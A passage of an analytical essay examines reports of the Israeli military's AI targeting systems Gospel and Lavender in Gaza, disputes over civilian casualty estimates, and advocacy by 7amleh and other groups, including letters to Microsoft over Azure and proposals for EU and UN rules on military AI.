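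Both sides could be describing the same limits. A. said that officers could kill 20 civilians in bombing a Hamas member "even without special permission", which would be consistent with a threshold above which strikes needed higher approval. The two sides disagree about whether anyone assessed the proportionality of strikes below that threshold. A. said that in practice proportionality did not exist. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends the military, but accepts that early in the war the military let tactical commanders carry out attacks with higher expected civilian casualties than before.

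Individual assessments would not address Ben Daniel's objection about the total harm. The previous section wrongly attributed part of that argument to Nashif, who is not known to have made it.

The accounts conflict more directly on the largest strikes. The military says it never authorised an attack that sought only to kill a single commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. B. recalled a strike on a battalion commander on 2 December 2023 in which "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians". The military's denial may not cover that strike, since it is limited to attacks that sought "only" to kill one commander, and the military also says it struck senior figures who were with other militants at important military sites.

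### Counting the people in a house

A proportionality assessment depends on an accurate estimate of who is inside. Abraham's sources said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house where ten had lived. But people who stay behind may crowd together, so an estimate that is right for a neighbourhood can be badly wrong for a particular house. One source said the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

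In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them. The military's evacuation monitor also relied on phone locations, which power cuts made less reliable. An occupied area might look empty if people could not charge their phones.

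The military called criticism of its reliance on evacuation rates partial and flawed, and said its estimates had been highly accurate. It also said it used other precautions where feasible, including surveillance, the timing of strikes and the choice of weapon. But it accepted that in certain phases officers had lacked the time or resources to use some methods of assessing casualties. It held that this broke no law, because commanders must judge a strike by the information reasonably available beforehand, not by its results.

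That is the correct legal test, but it also requires commanders to make reasonable use of the information they can get. An army under immediate attack may have no time to watch a house, but striking a junior militant asleep at home is usually less urgent. Abraham's sources said the army skipped this surveillance to save time.

Sometimes the army had identified the man it wanted but bombed a house he had already left. One source recalled learning that a man was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. After strikes on junior militants, the sources said, the army had also stopped checking whether the target was dead and how many other people it had killed.

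## Calls for investigation and accountability

Reconstructing the strikes on junior militants now requires witnesses in Gaza or access to military records. Before most of these details were public, Kawash and 7amleh wanted Israel held accountable for its use of AI, but they did not ask for an inquiry that could obtain such records.

### The 7amleh paper's demands

In her conclusion, Kawash calls for urgent, coordinated international intervention to protect Palestinians from the risks of AI, and for Israel to answer for its AI abuses. She wants to limit the profits that Israel, Israeli companies and others involved in these abuses make from selling harmful AI. She also wants a legal framework based on human rights, and elsewhere in the paper she writes that the world badly needs enforceable international rules on AI warfare.

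She does not say who should intervene, how to limit the profits, or whether accountability means a court case, sanctions or something else.

Her eight recommendations are more practical, and most have little to do with war. Seven of them are:

- a worldwide campaign to raise awareness of how AI harms Palestinians
- the inclusion of Palestine in companies' tests for ethics, safety and bias
- access to the data that companies use to train popular AI tools
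- teaching materials on how AI works and what risks it poses
- research into tools that detect AI-generated media
- AI content and chatbots based on Palestinian histories and archives
- the use of AI to document human rights abuses and media bias

Kawash also proposes a Palestinian group to monitor human rights abuses that result from unethical uses of AI. It would pressure technology companies complicit in using AI against Palestinians and their supporters, and try to hold them to account. Kawash does not say who would run or fund the group, or what counts as complicity. A company that writes targeting software would very likely count, but she leaves open whether one that sells the army ordinary data storage would too.

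A group like 7amleh could interview survivors and document bombed houses, but it could not see what the Gospel had recommended or why an officer agreed. It would have more influence over a company that cares about its reputation than over the army that runs the system.

The eight recommendations do not include a formal investigation of the Gospel, and only the one for an awareness campaign explicitly mentions military applications. The paper describes all eight as ready for immediate action, which may be why they require so little of governments.

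Jalal Abukhater, 7amleh's policy manager, explained the group's focus on companies in a publication by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. "We do not engage Israel," he said. He described pressure on the companies that help power Israel's AI systems as a way to hold Israel accountable for war crimes.

### Requests to the army and statements from the UN

In December 2023, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel filed a freedom of information request about the military's use of AI in targeting. This was more direct than Kawash's recommendations, which do not include a request to the institution that holds the records. But governments commonly withhold targeting methods on security grounds, and a request for documents cannot make an officer testify.

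On 15 April 2024, twelve days after the Lavender investigation appeared, UN experts responded to reports about the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? systems. They said the reports, "if proven true", would help explain the number of deaths and the destruction of homes in Gaza. They also called for a reparative approach to rebuilding. The experts were more cautious than many campaigners because they treated the reports as unproven.

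### European law

In mid-2024, 7amleh published a second paper on AI, Afef Abrougui's *The European Union's AI Act and its Implications for Palestinian Digital Rights*, which cites the Lavender investigation and quotes the UN experts. Kawash had listed the Act among existing initiatives, alongside a UN advisory body and a British summit on AI safety, and had warned that such initiatives might take years to have any effect. She described how the Act sorts AI systems by risk but did not mention that it excludes military ones.

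Abrougui quotes Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, which excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence, or national security purposes". Removing this exclusion would not bring the Gospel under the Act, because the Israeli army uses it outside the EU.

Abrougui is more concerned about exports. A European company can sell Israel a system that the Act bans at home, without following the Act's safeguards. She asks governments to regulate AI exports, especially to conflict zones, and to require human rights impact assessments for AI used abroad. She also wants the EU to extend its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which makes large companies address the harm they cause, to smaller companies. She thinks journalists and civil society groups should investigate European AI systems that support the occupation. She does not ask for an official inquiry into Lavender.

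Export rules would affect the Gospel or Lavender only if either depended on European products, and Abrougui offers no evidence that either does. Her examples are surveillance cameras in East Jerusalem made by the Dutch company TKH Security and the Italian company Videotec. She acknowledges that it is unclear how much AI European companies supply to the Israeli government. Her proposals are better suited to facial recognition at checkpoints than to the selection of targets in Gaza.

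### The letters to Microsoft

7amleh made its most specific demands of Microsoft. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Sources in the unit said the calls had helped officers research and identify bombing targets, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025).

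In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. After the August report, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a formal review and noted that its terms of service prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft said it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

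The next day, 7amleh, Access Now, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Fight for the Future and Human Rights Watch wrote to Microsoft. Their main demands, set out in 7amleh's *Human Rights Organizations Call for Accountability and Transparency* (2025), were that Microsoft publish its full findings and end its business with the Israeli military and other government bodies wherever evidence showed that this business contributed to grave abuses. EFF reported that the groups also asked how Microsoft would provide a remedy, including reparations, to Palestinians who had been harmed.

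Microsoft announced the restriction the day before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Microsoft said The Guardian's article prompted its review. The journalists had sources inside Unit 8200, and a monitoring group of the kind Kawash proposed might struggle to find such sources. Sada Social's earlier call to investigate Meta lacked comparable evidence.

Microsoft's restriction covered certain cloud storage and AI services, and did not switch off the Gospel or Lavender. Microsoft imposed it over the storage of phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied Israel's defence ministry with other products, some of them for security and military purposes.

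### The second letter

On 7 May 2026, 7amleh and four of the other groups wrote again, this time without Human Rights Watch. EFF gives the date, and the text is in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. The groups addressed it to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Brad Smith, its president. They had learned that the law firm had finished its review, but Microsoft had not published the findings. They made four demands:

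1. Publish the findings in full, naming the organisations and services under review.
2. Suspend business with Israeli government bodies where evidence shows that it contributes to grave abuses, and responsibly end those relationships.
3. Remove Microsoft's tools and knowledge from the military's reach so that they cannot contribute to abuses.
4. Examine all related contracts and take measures such as ending the supply of technology for surveillance, security or military activities.

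They also asked nine questions, including what business Microsoft still had with Unit 8200, and wanted a reply by 15 May.

The groups argued that Microsoft had played a substantial role in the assault on Gaza by making targeting on such a scale possible. They cited Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, commander of the military's central computing unit, who said in July 2024 that commercial cloud services were essential to its systems, including its target database. These services were especially important after the military ran out of its own computing capacity when the ground invasion began on 27 October 2023. Leaked documents showed that the military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools was 64 times higher by the end of March 2024 than in September 2023.

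This is good evidence that the military depended on commercial cloud computing, but it does not show that the Gospel or Lavender ran on Microsoft's servers. The groups themselves report that translation and a large language model made up almost three-quarters of the ministry's use, and speech tools made up the rest. These tools could turn intercepted calls into searchable text, which might help an analyst or a targeting system. The cloud capacity the army added after 27 October also cannot explain most of the opening bombardment, because the army counted 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war and had probably struck most of them before that date.

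The groups also wrote that Microsoft had allegedly helped move the surveillance data from Europe to Israel before cutting off the services. If so, Unit 8200 still had the calls after it lost access to those services.

Soon after the letter, Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that Alon Haimovich, general manager of Microsoft Israel, would leave following the investigation. EFF complained that outsiders should not have to infer how his departure was connected to the company's findings.

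By early June, Microsoft had said its investigation was complete. It had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. But the investigators did not examine the contents of the military's data, so they could not establish whether the calls had helped officers choose targets.

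Microsoft promised stricter checks before making deals with security agencies. Adelson (2026) reported in the Hebrew article *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* that it also planned new channels for employees to report concerns. These changes could affect future contracts, but they are not the reparations 7amleh and its partners had raised. Still, Microsoft withdrew services without a court order or a new law, so Kawash had some reason to think pressure on companies could work.

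### International rules on autonomous weapons

Kawash's call for binding rules overlaps with a long-running debate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a November 2024 working paper for the treaty's members, the State of Palestine (2024) complained that governments preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in theory and were reluctant to mention Israel. It named the Gospel and Lavender and called their widespread use the primary reason for the large number of civilian deaths in Gaza.

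That goes further than the evidence, since commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept and which bombs to use.

The State of Palestine asked for a binding ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people, and a moratorium on developing them until then. Neither measure would clearly cover Gospel and Lavender, the two systems it named. Even Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says they are not autonomous weapons, though it considers both a serious concern. The State of Palestine also demanded an arms embargo on Israel, which would restrict the army's supplies regardless of how it chose its targets.

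On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

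A binding text limited to autonomous weapons would have the same gap. Simply requiring a person to approve each attack would not help much either, since officers reportedly already did this in about 20 seconds. In June 2026, a civil society coalition warned that keeping a "human in the loop" could amount to "rubber-stamping" killing at much greater speed (JURIST, *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*, 2026). To change what the officers did, a rule would have to specify what they must check and give them time to do it.

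Governments are also discussing military AI more broadly. In June 2026, they held informal exchanges in Geneva with other interested groups under a General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch prepared a briefing for the exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which refers to the organization's research on Israel's digital tools in Gaza. Decision-support systems fit this broader subject much better, but informal exchanges do not themselves create binding rules.

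The law of war already applies to an attack whether or not software recommended the target. To investigate a strike in Gaza, prosecutors need evidence of what the officers knew and checked. A new treaty could set clearer duties for armies that use such software, but prosecutors can investigate without one.

### What Israel has investigated and disclosed

In September 2026, Israel's army chief ordered an inquiry into the documentary *NAZA*. Such an inquiry might test what the witnesses said or try to identify them, but that is different from examining the software and the strikes that followed from it.

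The military has published an explainer on the systems but no figures on how often officers rejected their recommendations. In April 2024 it denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives", The Independent reported. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's 2023 lecture on ranking possible militants.

An investigator with access to Lavender's scores, the approval records and the strike logs could resolve much of this dispute. The records might show how long officers spent on each name, what else they consulted and how often they refused approval. In its letters, 7amleh asked Microsoft for the company's own findings, which could show what Microsoft supplied but not how an officer decided to bomb a particular house.
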